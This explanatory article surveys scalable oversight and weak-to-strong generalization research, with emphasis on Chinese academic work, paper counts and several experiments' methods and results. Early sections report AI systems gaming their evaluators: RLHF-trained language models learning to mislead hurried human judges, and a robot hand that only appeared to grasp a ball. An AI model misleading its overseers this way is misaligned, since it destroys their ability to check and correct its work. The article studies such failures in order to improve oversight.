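# Chinese academic research on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization

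## What scalable oversight is and which methods belong to it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. The term also covers the methods meant to solve this problem, most of which give the supervisor some kind of AI help. A paper in which one language model grades another may have nothing to do with the problem, so whether Chinese universities neglect the subject, as some commentators say, depends a good deal on which papers are counted.

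The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the owner would inspect the room for a few hours and then rate the job, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and it can score well on those by sweeping the mess under the rug. The problem in this example is a shortage of human time. By 2022, the concern had shifted to human ability, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) refers to "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

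### A proof that its grader cannot follow

In mathematics, for example, a group called the First Proof team posed ten research-level problems from its members' unpublished papers in February 2026 and invited AI companies to try them. The team also tested language models on the problems. Scientific American reported that the models produced a confident proof for every problem and that two of the ten were correct. OpenAI published its own model's attempts at all ten. Its staff at first believed that the proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed their minds after reading the First Proof team's commentary and other people's analysis (OpenAI, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the proof was incorrect.

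It took specialists to settle that, and Nature reported that mathematicians formally graded the answers for the second round, in June. Scalable oversight deals with cases where no such specialist exists, or where there are too few to read everything a model writes.

Now suppose a company wants to train a model to write better proofs and has only graders who cannot follow them. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. A person picks the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model r, to many such choices, usually with a formula that Ji, Qiu and colleagues set out in *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field:

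$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with a high r. Correctness affects this procedure only through the person's choices. If the person stops following the argument on page 12, a valid step on page 13 gets the same reward as a step with a plausible-looking gap, and a confident tone may get a slightly higher one.

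Ji and colleagues retell a similar case from 2017, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a small ball while human annotators judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to place itself in front of the lens so that it only appeared to hold the ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first author was at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the co-authors were at Tsinghua, American universities and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave 35 freelancers three minutes each to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten students ten minutes each to judge a program. They then compared these judgments with known correct answers. The evaluators approved between 6 and 14.3 percentage points more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although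 the models' accuracy barely changed. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect those figures show. On the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained saw a passage cut so short that it did not contain the answers to most questions. After the researchers fixed one of the experiments, accuracy rose with the reward, but they did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that people in a hurry do not read the whole passage either. Both sides accept that rewarding approval can teach a model to mislead, but it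 is still unclear how strongly an ordinary training run does so.

### The methods and where they came from

Most of the methods are meant to make the supervisor a better judge. They rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most of them also rely on splitting a hard task into pieces that are easier to check.

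A critique model, or critic, finds and explains errors in another model's output. Someone grading a long proof, for example, gets a list of suspect steps to check. According to Ji and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they might otherwise have missed.

A judge model scores or ranks outputs in place of a person. The usual starting point is Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), in which a model gives feedback according to written principles. A verifier only checks whether an answer, a reasoning step or a proof is correct, and it can be a trained model or an ordinary program. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that, in mathematics, supervising each step can work better than supervising only the final answer.

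In an oversight debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, assuming that it is generally easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. Multi-agent debate has a similar name but a different purpose. Several models exchange arguments to improve a joint answer, and a weaker judge isn't required.

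In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues also proposed in 2018, a person who cannot answer a hard question alone splits it into parts for AI assistants to solve. The combined result becomes training data for the next, more capable assistant, and the procedure repeats.

Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, has the same structure but uses the assistants to evaluate work. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a city plan. Nobody can rate a whole plan at a glance, so one assistant helps assess the traffic scheme, and others help assess road widths for that assistant. A person then rates the plan with their help and trains the planner on the ratings. Recursive critique applies the same idea to criticism, with the supervisor judging critiques of critiques instead of the original answer. Bowman and colleagues had already described a similar loop in 2022, in which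 people train a critique assistant by the same assisted method as the model it criticises.

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and it does not depend on answers being easy to judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that strong models trained this way outperformed the weaker model. The method does not make the supervisor any stronger. Researchers hope that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and needs only a rough indication of what people want.

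It is unclear how well these methods work outside the laboratory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and notes that the evidence for step-by-step reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. This presumably refers to protocols such as debate, since companies do train models on AI feedback.

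### The capability-gap test

An experiment with any of these methods bears on oversight only if the overseer is weaker or less informed than the system it oversees, and the experimenters score the result against answers the overseer did not have. An overseer without that disadvantage could have done the work itself. The separate answers are needed because an overseer's satisfaction does not show that the result is correct. For example, the readers of the proof for problem 2 were satisfied at first.

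The test derives from a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues later tried in simplified form. Researchers choose a task on which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. Their participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions or questions about a long story they had five minutes to read. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

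The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others; on the story questions, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded people also outscored the model, so for them there was no gap in the model's favor to study.

Using a large model to grade the answers of a much smaller chatbot does not count as scalable oversight, because the grader is more capable than the system it grades, though it may be a cheap and accurate way to compare chatbots. An experiment does count if a small model labels the training data for a large one and the researchers score the large model against correct answers that the small model was not given.

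Burns and colleagues' work is of this second sort. They acknowledge, however, that they checked their results against the true answers many times while refining their methods, which a real overseer of a superhuman system could not do. As a precaution, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Passing a sandwiching experiment is limited evidence that an oversight method works, because success also depends on the size of the capability gap between the overseer and the system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a game between unequal players and estimated that, with a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. The sandwiching design also assumes that techniques that succeed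 where an expert can check them will succeed where no expert exists. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes this as a hope, and no sandwiching experiment can confirm it.

### Superalignment and the Peking University survey

The word "superalignment" comes from OpenAI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and on 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to do this for systems much smarter than humans, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the team, which would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike gave the deadline as four years, or mid-2027, in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

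OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at great scale. To train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, the company proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, an approach it called scalable oversight. The older methods belong to this line of work. OpenAI also proposed a second line, generalization, which meant understanding and controlling how models extend human oversight to tasks that humans cannot supervise. The team's first paper, by Burns and colleagues, was on generalization. SiliconANGLE covered it on 14 December 2023 in *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*.

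Burns and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight, which improves people's ability to supervise, from their own work on weak-to-strong generalization, which aimed to make models behave well even where supervision is unreliable. Many Chinese papers put both under the heading of superalignment. This looser usage is defensible because in both cases a supervisor is training a system whose work it cannot check. OpenAI later dissolved their team. Days afterward, in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised computing power.

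By then Chinese researchers had a full account of these methods from within China, in a survey by Ji and colleagues. Most of its authors were at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. The survey is in English, is meant to be "beginner-friendly", and has a companion website with tutorials and paper collections. Its chapter on scalable oversight groups AI feedback, critiques and sandwiching as extensions of RLHF, then covers amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate in separate sections with pseudocode. It also includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 approach in which the machine is uncertain what a person wants and must infer it from their behaviour, which removes much of its incentive to game the feedback.

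Ji and colleagues cover weak-to-strong generalization in a separate section directly afterwards. They present it as an option for tasks where judging the work is no easier than doing it, so that splitting the task up and adding AI assistance does not help. The Peking University group's revision of 27 February 2024 already includes the section, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's paper came out. The section also cites work by Ji and others that might combine weak-to-strong training with amplification.

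However, the survey uses the term "scalable oversight" more loosely than the capability-gap test allows. Ji and colleagues include feedback from GPT-4 or other very capable models, but when such a model labels data for a smaller one, the supervisor is more capable than the model it supervises. They also cite a 2023 paper by Du and colleagues as a practical example of debate, though in that paper the models exchange answers until they converge on one, with no weaker judge to decide between them.

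## The claim of a Chinese gap and what paper counts show

Ji and colleagues' survey shows that researchers in Beijing knew these methods by early 2024, but it is not evidence that many Chinese groups went on to work on them. The suspicion that few did is hard to trace to a source. The closest is a brief remark in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), which noted "some preliminary attempts towards scalable oversight" in Chinese alignment research. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing that keeps a database of Chinese papers, did not call this a gap. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, describes a different weakness in Chinese AI safety, which is that independent organisations have almost no money.

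Neither source states outright that China has a scalable oversight gap, and the phrase could mean at least four things.

The simplest version of the claim is that Chinese groups have written few oversight papers. A count would settle this if the counters defined "oversight paper" beforehand. The claim could also mean that oversight makes up a smaller share of safety research in China than in the West. Testing that requires counts of oversight papers and of all safety papers for both China and the West, using the same definitions throughout. In a hypothetical case where Chinese groups wrote 10 oversight papers out of 200 safety papers and Western groups wrote 50 out of 1,000, China would have fewer oversight papers but the same share.

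The claim could instead be that particular methods are missing, for example that nobody in China works on debate with a weaker judge. Total paper counts can't test this. It requires a search for each method, by description as well as by name, and one solid paper would refute the claim for that method. The claim could also be that Chinese groups use the same methods for other purposes. A group might train a critic to raise a model's mathematics score, with no interest in supervising a system stronger than the critic. Testing this version requires reading the papers to check which model oversees which, whether there is a capability gap between them, and what the researchers were trying to improve.

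### Concordia AI's counts

For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. Chinese researchers published nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months.

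Concordia AI sorted the papers into six categories adapted from the work of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. These were alignment, robustness, systemic safety (such as misuse in science and the watermarking of AI text) and three kinds of monitoring (evaluations, interpretability and other monitoring work). Oversight falls under alignment, together with papers on making models forget dangerous knowledge, teaching AI agents social norms and testing whether a model's values carry over from one language to another. Alignment was the largest category, but the totals don't show how much of it concerned oversight. The only example Concordia AI gave of the "preliminary attempts" was work on weak-to-strong correction by Yang Yaodong of Peking University.

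The restriction to frontier models may also have removed some oversight work. Concordia AI acknowledges that it excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, and says this partly explains why interpretability looks so scarce in its data. Weak-to-strong papers could be excluded for the same reason, since their experiments need a weak model by design, and a university group with little computing power may well use a small model as the strong one too.

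Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reports about 18 papers a month in 2024, up from about 7 in 2023. The rate was steady through 2024, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off. Most of the work was still on alignment and robustness. The review highlights research on dual-use science, unlearning and interpretability, and counts 17 papers with "agent" in the title, but it gives no figure for oversight.

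If interest did level off, it soon rose again. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes to that edition a count of 57 papers for April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Labenz (2026) gives a consistent figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, from Concordia AI's online database. EconoTimes' two figures are for single months, so part of the rise could be noise. Still, 57 papers is more than nine times the monthly average for April to October 2023.

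Neither EconoTimes nor Labenz reports a separate number for oversight in the 2026 edition, and neither the 2024 report nor the review that followed it gives one. Growth on this scale makes it less likely that there are only a few oversight papers. If only one paper in twenty were about oversight, 57 papers a month would mean more than 30 oversight papers a year. But that share is a guess, and Concordia AI's published totals can't be used to estimate the real one.

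Concordia AI did once give scalable oversight its own heading, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter covering the first three months of that year. The editors chose the two papers under it as noteworthy examples from a large number of safety papers, so they show that such work existed but not how much of it there was.

### Which papers count as Chinese academic work

Concordia AI's database covers companies as well as universities. A stricter rule is more useful for a question about academic groups. Under this rule, a paper is Chinese academic work if its lead or senior authors are at a mainland university, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a state-backed laboratory. Papers written only by company staff and papers led from Hong Kong are labelled as such and not counted in the total. The lead author is usually listed first and has done most of the work, while the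 senior author is usually listed last and has supervised it. Concordia AI also uses senior authors to identify research groups. It calls the last two or three people listed on a paper "anchor" authors, and it calls a group "key" once one of its researchers has anchored at least three papers.

Under the stricter rule, only one of the newsletter's two oversight papers counts, the one on recursive critique by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. The paper on debate is excluded because it came from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, which is a corporate laboratory despite its name.

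The rule makes less difference to the count of key groups. Concordia AI found 11 in May 2024, including two company labs, and 24 in December, including five. Without the company labs, the totals are 9 and 19. The two in May appear to have been ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft is an American firm, and Concordia AI notes that ByteDance's relevant researchers worked in the United States, so crediting either lab's papers to Chinese academia would be odd.

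EconoTimes reports that the number of key groups had reached 28 by July 2026, with 20 of them at universities. Some of the other eight also belong in an academic count. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. Counting only universities would exclude the papers it wrote without a university. But the lab also trains its own large models, so the line between a state lab and a company lab is less clear than a universities-only rule suggests.

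Joint papers are harder to assign to a country or region. The same 2025 newsletter describes one safety paper from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and another from the City University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft. Whether these count as mainland or Hong Kong papers depends on who the first and last authors are. Wen and colleagues' RLHF study counts as Chinese academic work because of its first author, but its co-authors equally justify counting it as American.

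### Comparable figures for the West

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts both sides in the same way. The country table in its *AI safety* data covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every country where at least one author worked.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
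| Share of the world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |

On these figures, China published a little over half as many safety articles as the United States and was catching up quickly. The gap was wider among the most influential articles. An earlier edition of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, from April 2024, reported that among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, 58% had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors.

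These numbers cover a much larger field than Concordia AI's. China's 6,772 articles over six years average about 94 a month, whereas Concordia AI found 18 a month in 2024, even after output had risen well above its earlier level. Most of the difference must come from the definition of safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains that the Georgetown researchers chose a broad definition that was not limited to existential risks. Dividing Concordia AI's count for China by the Observatory's count for the United States would therefore produce a meaningless ratio.

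The only narrower comparison is a personal estimate by Labenz, who puts output from the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world at 50 to a few hundred papers a month, compared with 50 to 60 from China. On that estimate, China's output would be anywhere from about equal to several times smaller.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that Chinese-affiliated authors, compared with American ones, are less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall. This is partly because China publishes so much AI research. The five institutions with the most AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese, according to the Observatory's *The state of global AI research*. Safety is therefore probably a smaller part of AI research in China than in the United States. The Observatory's country figures don't separate oversight from other safety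 research, so they don't show whether oversight is also a smaller part of safety research in China than in the United States.

Labenz also describes the Chinese papers as near one-to-one analogs of Western work. If that were true of the whole field, it would be a good reason to doubt that any method is missing. But judging by their titles, the eight published papers he lists cover subjects such as self-replication, deception, robustness and interpretability. None of the titles mentions oversight, critique or debate, so the list is weak evidence either way.

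### What a count leaves out

A keyword count depends on the words that authors use. A title search for "scalable oversight" would find the newsletter's paper on recursive critique but miss the one on debate, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A search for "superalignment" would find neither, even though Concordia AI introduces both papers as work on "superalignment techniques". A keyword count would also include any paper that uses the term, even if it fails the capability-gap test.

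Concordia AI explains that the usual Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, covers both AI safety (protection against accidents and misuse) and AI security (protection of AI systems from attack). Any paper count that relies on this term without further sorting will include a good deal of cybersecurity research.

Critique papers are probably the largest omission. A group that trains a model to find errors in mathematical solutions may well present the result as an advance in reasoning, without mentioning safety in the title or abstract. None of Concordia AI's six categories clearly covers such a paper, so it enters the database only if someone notices that the critic could help a person check a stronger model. Adding every critique paper would also be a mistake. Many critics are at least as capable as the models they check, so deciding which papers belong requires reading their experiments.

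Counts of journal articles and preprints also miss some Western work, because many Western researchers publish on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or on company blogs. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with papers, and according to an update, forum and blog posts were still being added. Arb Research tried to include early-stage ideas in a review of technical safety work from 2025 but conceded that it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone could already write a paper about.

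This makes Western research look smaller than it is. In China, safety research of this kind takes place largely in universities, where researchers have strong reasons to publish papers, so a paper count probably captures more of it. The Observatory's method also misses some Chinese work, because it omits articles without an English title or abstract. For scalable oversight, the missing Western posts are likely to matter more than the missing Chinese articles, because the field's vocabulary is English and the two Chinese papers in Concordia AI's newsletter both have English titles.

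## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the easiest oversight method to compare between countries, because Chinese and Western researchers mostly run the same experiment. Burns and colleagues designed it at OpenAI and released their code with the paper. The experiment uses two language models of different sizes and a set of questions with known answers. University groups can afford it because it doesn't require human participants or a state-of-the-art model.

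### The OpenAI experiment

One of the datasets in the experiment is SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Burns and colleagues turned each question into yes-or-no problems, in which a model sees the question with a proposed answer and has to judge whether the answer is correct. Half of the proposed answers are correct, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers then split the data in half and trained three models:

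1. The weak supervisor is a small model. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the first half of the data, using the correct labels.
2. The strong student is a large model. The weak supervisor labelled the second half of the data, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score is an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

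All three models take the same test. A student that only copied its supervisor would get the supervisor's score, and a student that ignored the supervisor's mistakes would come close to the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses where the student ends up between the two:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. It is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 100% if the student beats the ceiling. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, PGR is very sensitive to changes in the student's accuracy. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one extra point of student accuracy adds 50 percentage points to the PGR.

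Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They ran experiments on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it could exceed 40% when the supervisor was close to the student in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On the reward-model data, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because the reward model is the part of RLHF that stands in for human judgment. Burns and colleagues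 concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also tried a chain of models, in which the smallest labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. This helped in chess, where small gaps in model size were much easier to overcome than large ones. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the reward-model data.

### The confidence loss

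Plain training on weak labels rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also suggest that the student should not train for too long.

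The researchers' best remedy on language tasks was to mix the student's own opinion into the label. They changed the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, to

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from its target. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and α is 0.5, then the student's probability rounds to 0 and the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. This is below 0.5, so the student is still trained to judge the answer incorrect, whereas the weak label alone would train it to judge the answer correct.

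Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This presumably gives the student time to learn the task before its own predictions carry much weight in training. They also set the rounding cut-off so that half of the answers in each batch counted as correct, which is practical for yes-or-no questions but not for essays or proofs.

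The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It gave slightly worse results than plain training when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

For the language tasks, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking the student against weak labels, as a real overseer would have to. They also tested cheating by stopping when true accuracy was highest. With plain training, this raised the PGR by about 10 percentage points. Using the correct answers to choose settings can therefore produce gains about as large as those reported for many new methods.

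Burns and colleagues had another reservation, which also applies to most of the Chinese follow-ups. Questions like those in SciQ very likely appear in some form in large models' training text. The student may therefore need only a hint to recall material it was trained on, whereas nobody will have written down a superhuman model's knowledge.

### Better supervisors

About two months later, Sang, Wang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University published the first response from a Chinese university, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024). They tried to make the supervisor's labels more accurate and ran all their experiments on the SciQ dataset.

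The researchers began with ensembles, which combine several weak models into one supervisor. In bagging, each model trains on a different random sample of the data, and the models then vote. Seventeen copies of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model, scored 68.9% together, while a single copy scored 66.1%. The students gained less; the smallest improved by 1.9 percentage points, the next by 1.2, and the largest not at all. The researchers also tried boosting, in which each new model concentrates on the questions that earlier ones got wrong. It raised the supervisor's accuracy by at most one percentage point and made most of the students slightly worse.

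Sang and colleagues got better results by letting the strong model help its supervisor. The supervisor was a chat version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, an untrained copy of the student first wrote some background information, which the supervisor read before judging the proposed answer.

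The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. When the researchers repeated the labelling 11 times and combined the results, the supervisor reached 76.8% and the student 85.1%. A 9.2-point improvement in the labels therefore raised the student's accuracy by 2.5 points. This may be because the student was already 15 points more accurate than its supervisor without any help, so better labels had less to add. The help also consisted of knowledge the student already had, passed back to it through the labels.

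In another version, two copies of the strong model argued for opposite verdicts before the supervisor decided. The supervisor's labels were less accurate than those it gave without help, and Sang and colleagues suspect that the long arguments confused such a small model. They also proposed, but did not test, a long-term plan similar to OpenAI's chain of models, in which each aligned student supervises a stronger one.

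*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses several weak models as supervisors to imitate the variety of human opinion, since people who label data often disagree. It keeps the supervisors' disagreements instead of settling them by vote. The lead and senior authors are at Tsinghua University, with co-authors at Shanghai AI Lab and Cambridge.

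In their method, the student produces two positive numbers for each question, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", rather than a single probability. The ratio between them gives the probability, and their size indicates how much evidence the student has. For example, 8 and 2 mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct, while 80 and 20 mean the same chance with more evidence. Training fits these numbers to the labels of all the supervisors and penalises evidence for the wrong side. The student can therefore stay uncertain about a question on which its supervisors disagree.

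On SciQ, Cui and colleagues used five supervisors with roughly a billion parameters each and accuracies between 68.5% and 73.1%. The student, Qwen-7B, had a ceiling of 89.8%. The best student with a single supervisor reached a PGR of 71%. Training on all five with a simple average of their losses gave 75%, and the Bayesian method gave 83%.

All three of those students also used OpenAI's confidence loss. Without it, the Bayesian student scored 83.1%, no better than the 83.2% of a student that learned from only one of the five supervisors. The Bayesian method's advantage on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading comprehension, was also much larger with the confidence loss. The extra supervisors therefore helped mainly when combined with the confidence loss.

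Cui and colleagues then moved from yes-or-no judgments to text generation. The model must extract and label the relevant details in a request to a home assistant, such as a reminder about a meeting at 3:45. Different models split words into different pieces, so the supervisor's probabilities don't line up with the student's. The researchers therefore calculated the supervisor's probability for each whole word and divided it among the student's pieces. When they skipped this step and treated the supervisors' text as certain, the students did worse than the supervisors on average.

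The results were also much less stable than on SciQ. A student with a single supervisor sometimes scored below its supervisor. The Bayesian method with five supervisors reached an average PGR of 67%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over three runs. Simple averaging without the confidence loss reached 61%, and this 6-point difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

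This part of the work also relied on correct answers. The researchers took the student's training settings from the run on true labels and gave more weight to supervisors that performed better. When they weighted the supervisors equally, PGR dropped from 67% to 59%.

### Deciding which labels to use

Better labels are expensive, and some existing ones may do more harm than good. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) therefore uses the weak model's labels only where the strong model needs them. The paper comes from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, so it is company research rather than academic work, but it includes a useful comparison of methods on the same models and data.

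Their method trains the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, moved one-tenth of the way towards the labels of similar questions.

The table gives the PGR in percent with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, mostly about a passage of text. The four losses listed between the confidence loss and the selective method are other ways to make a student less sensitive to wrong labels. The product loss is also from OpenAI, and the rest are from later papers.

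| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Product loss | 58.3 | 32.3 | 36.1 |
| Adaptive loss | 60.4 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| Reverse KL loss | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 52.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 |
| Selective method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

None of the alternative losses is best on every dataset. The confidence loss added almost 15 percentage points on SciQ and nothing on CosmosQA, and with GPT-2 as the supervisor it lowered the PGR on BoolQ to −11%. The selective method came first on all three datasets with both supervisors, although its lead on BoolQ in the table is only 0.06 points of accuracy.

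But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the competing methods had less data. The student needs practice questions with correct answers to learn what it knows, and Lang and colleagues took these from ARC, another set of science questions. They also ran a version that trained on the ARC questions but then used all the weak labels. Its PGR was 64.4% on SciQ, 33.1% on BoolQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. Its improvement over plain training was about three-quarters of the selective method's on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA.

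A real overseer might well have correct answers to easier questions, so using ARC is fair, unlike tuning on the test task. But the student's ability to predict which questions it can answer then has to carry over from easy questions to hard ones. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a question the student can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it cannot. Guessing gives 50%. Overall, the researchers describe their results as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties. After training on ARC alone, the score was 89% on SciQ and about 80% on CosmosQA, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it was 48%, no better than guessing.

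Cui and colleagues' 83% on SciQ is also not directly comparable with the 71% in the table, because the two groups used different supervisors and their students had different ceilings. With a single supervisor, the same confidence loss reached up to 71% in Cui and colleagues' experiment but only about 60% in this one.

### Filtering and relabelling, step by step

Mathematics problems are harder for this kind of training because the student has to learn from a whole worked solution, and an error anywhere can spoil it. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, developed a method for such problems that never asks whether an answer is correct. The lead and senior authors are at Fudan University in Shanghai. The method works as follows:

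1. The weak model writes ten step-by-step solutions to each training question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label. Its confidence is the number of solutions that reach it, divided by ten.
3. Questions with a confidence above a chosen threshold go into training set A, together with the weak model's solutions. The others go into a discard pile.
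4. The strong model trains on set A.
5. The newly trained strong model writes several solutions to each discarded question. Questions on which it mostly agrees with itself go into training set B, with its own solutions.
6. The researchers return to the original, untrained copy of the strong model and train it on sets A and B together.

Suppose the threshold is 70%. On a problem about ratios, eight of the weak model's ten solutions give the answer 24, so the problem goes into set A with that answer. On a counting problem, the most common answer appears only three times, so the problem goes into the discard pile. After training on set A, the strong model tries the counting problem and gets the same answer nine times out of ten, so the problem goes into set B.

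Steps 5 and 6 are there because filtering alone tends to remove the harder questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse even though the labels were more accurate.

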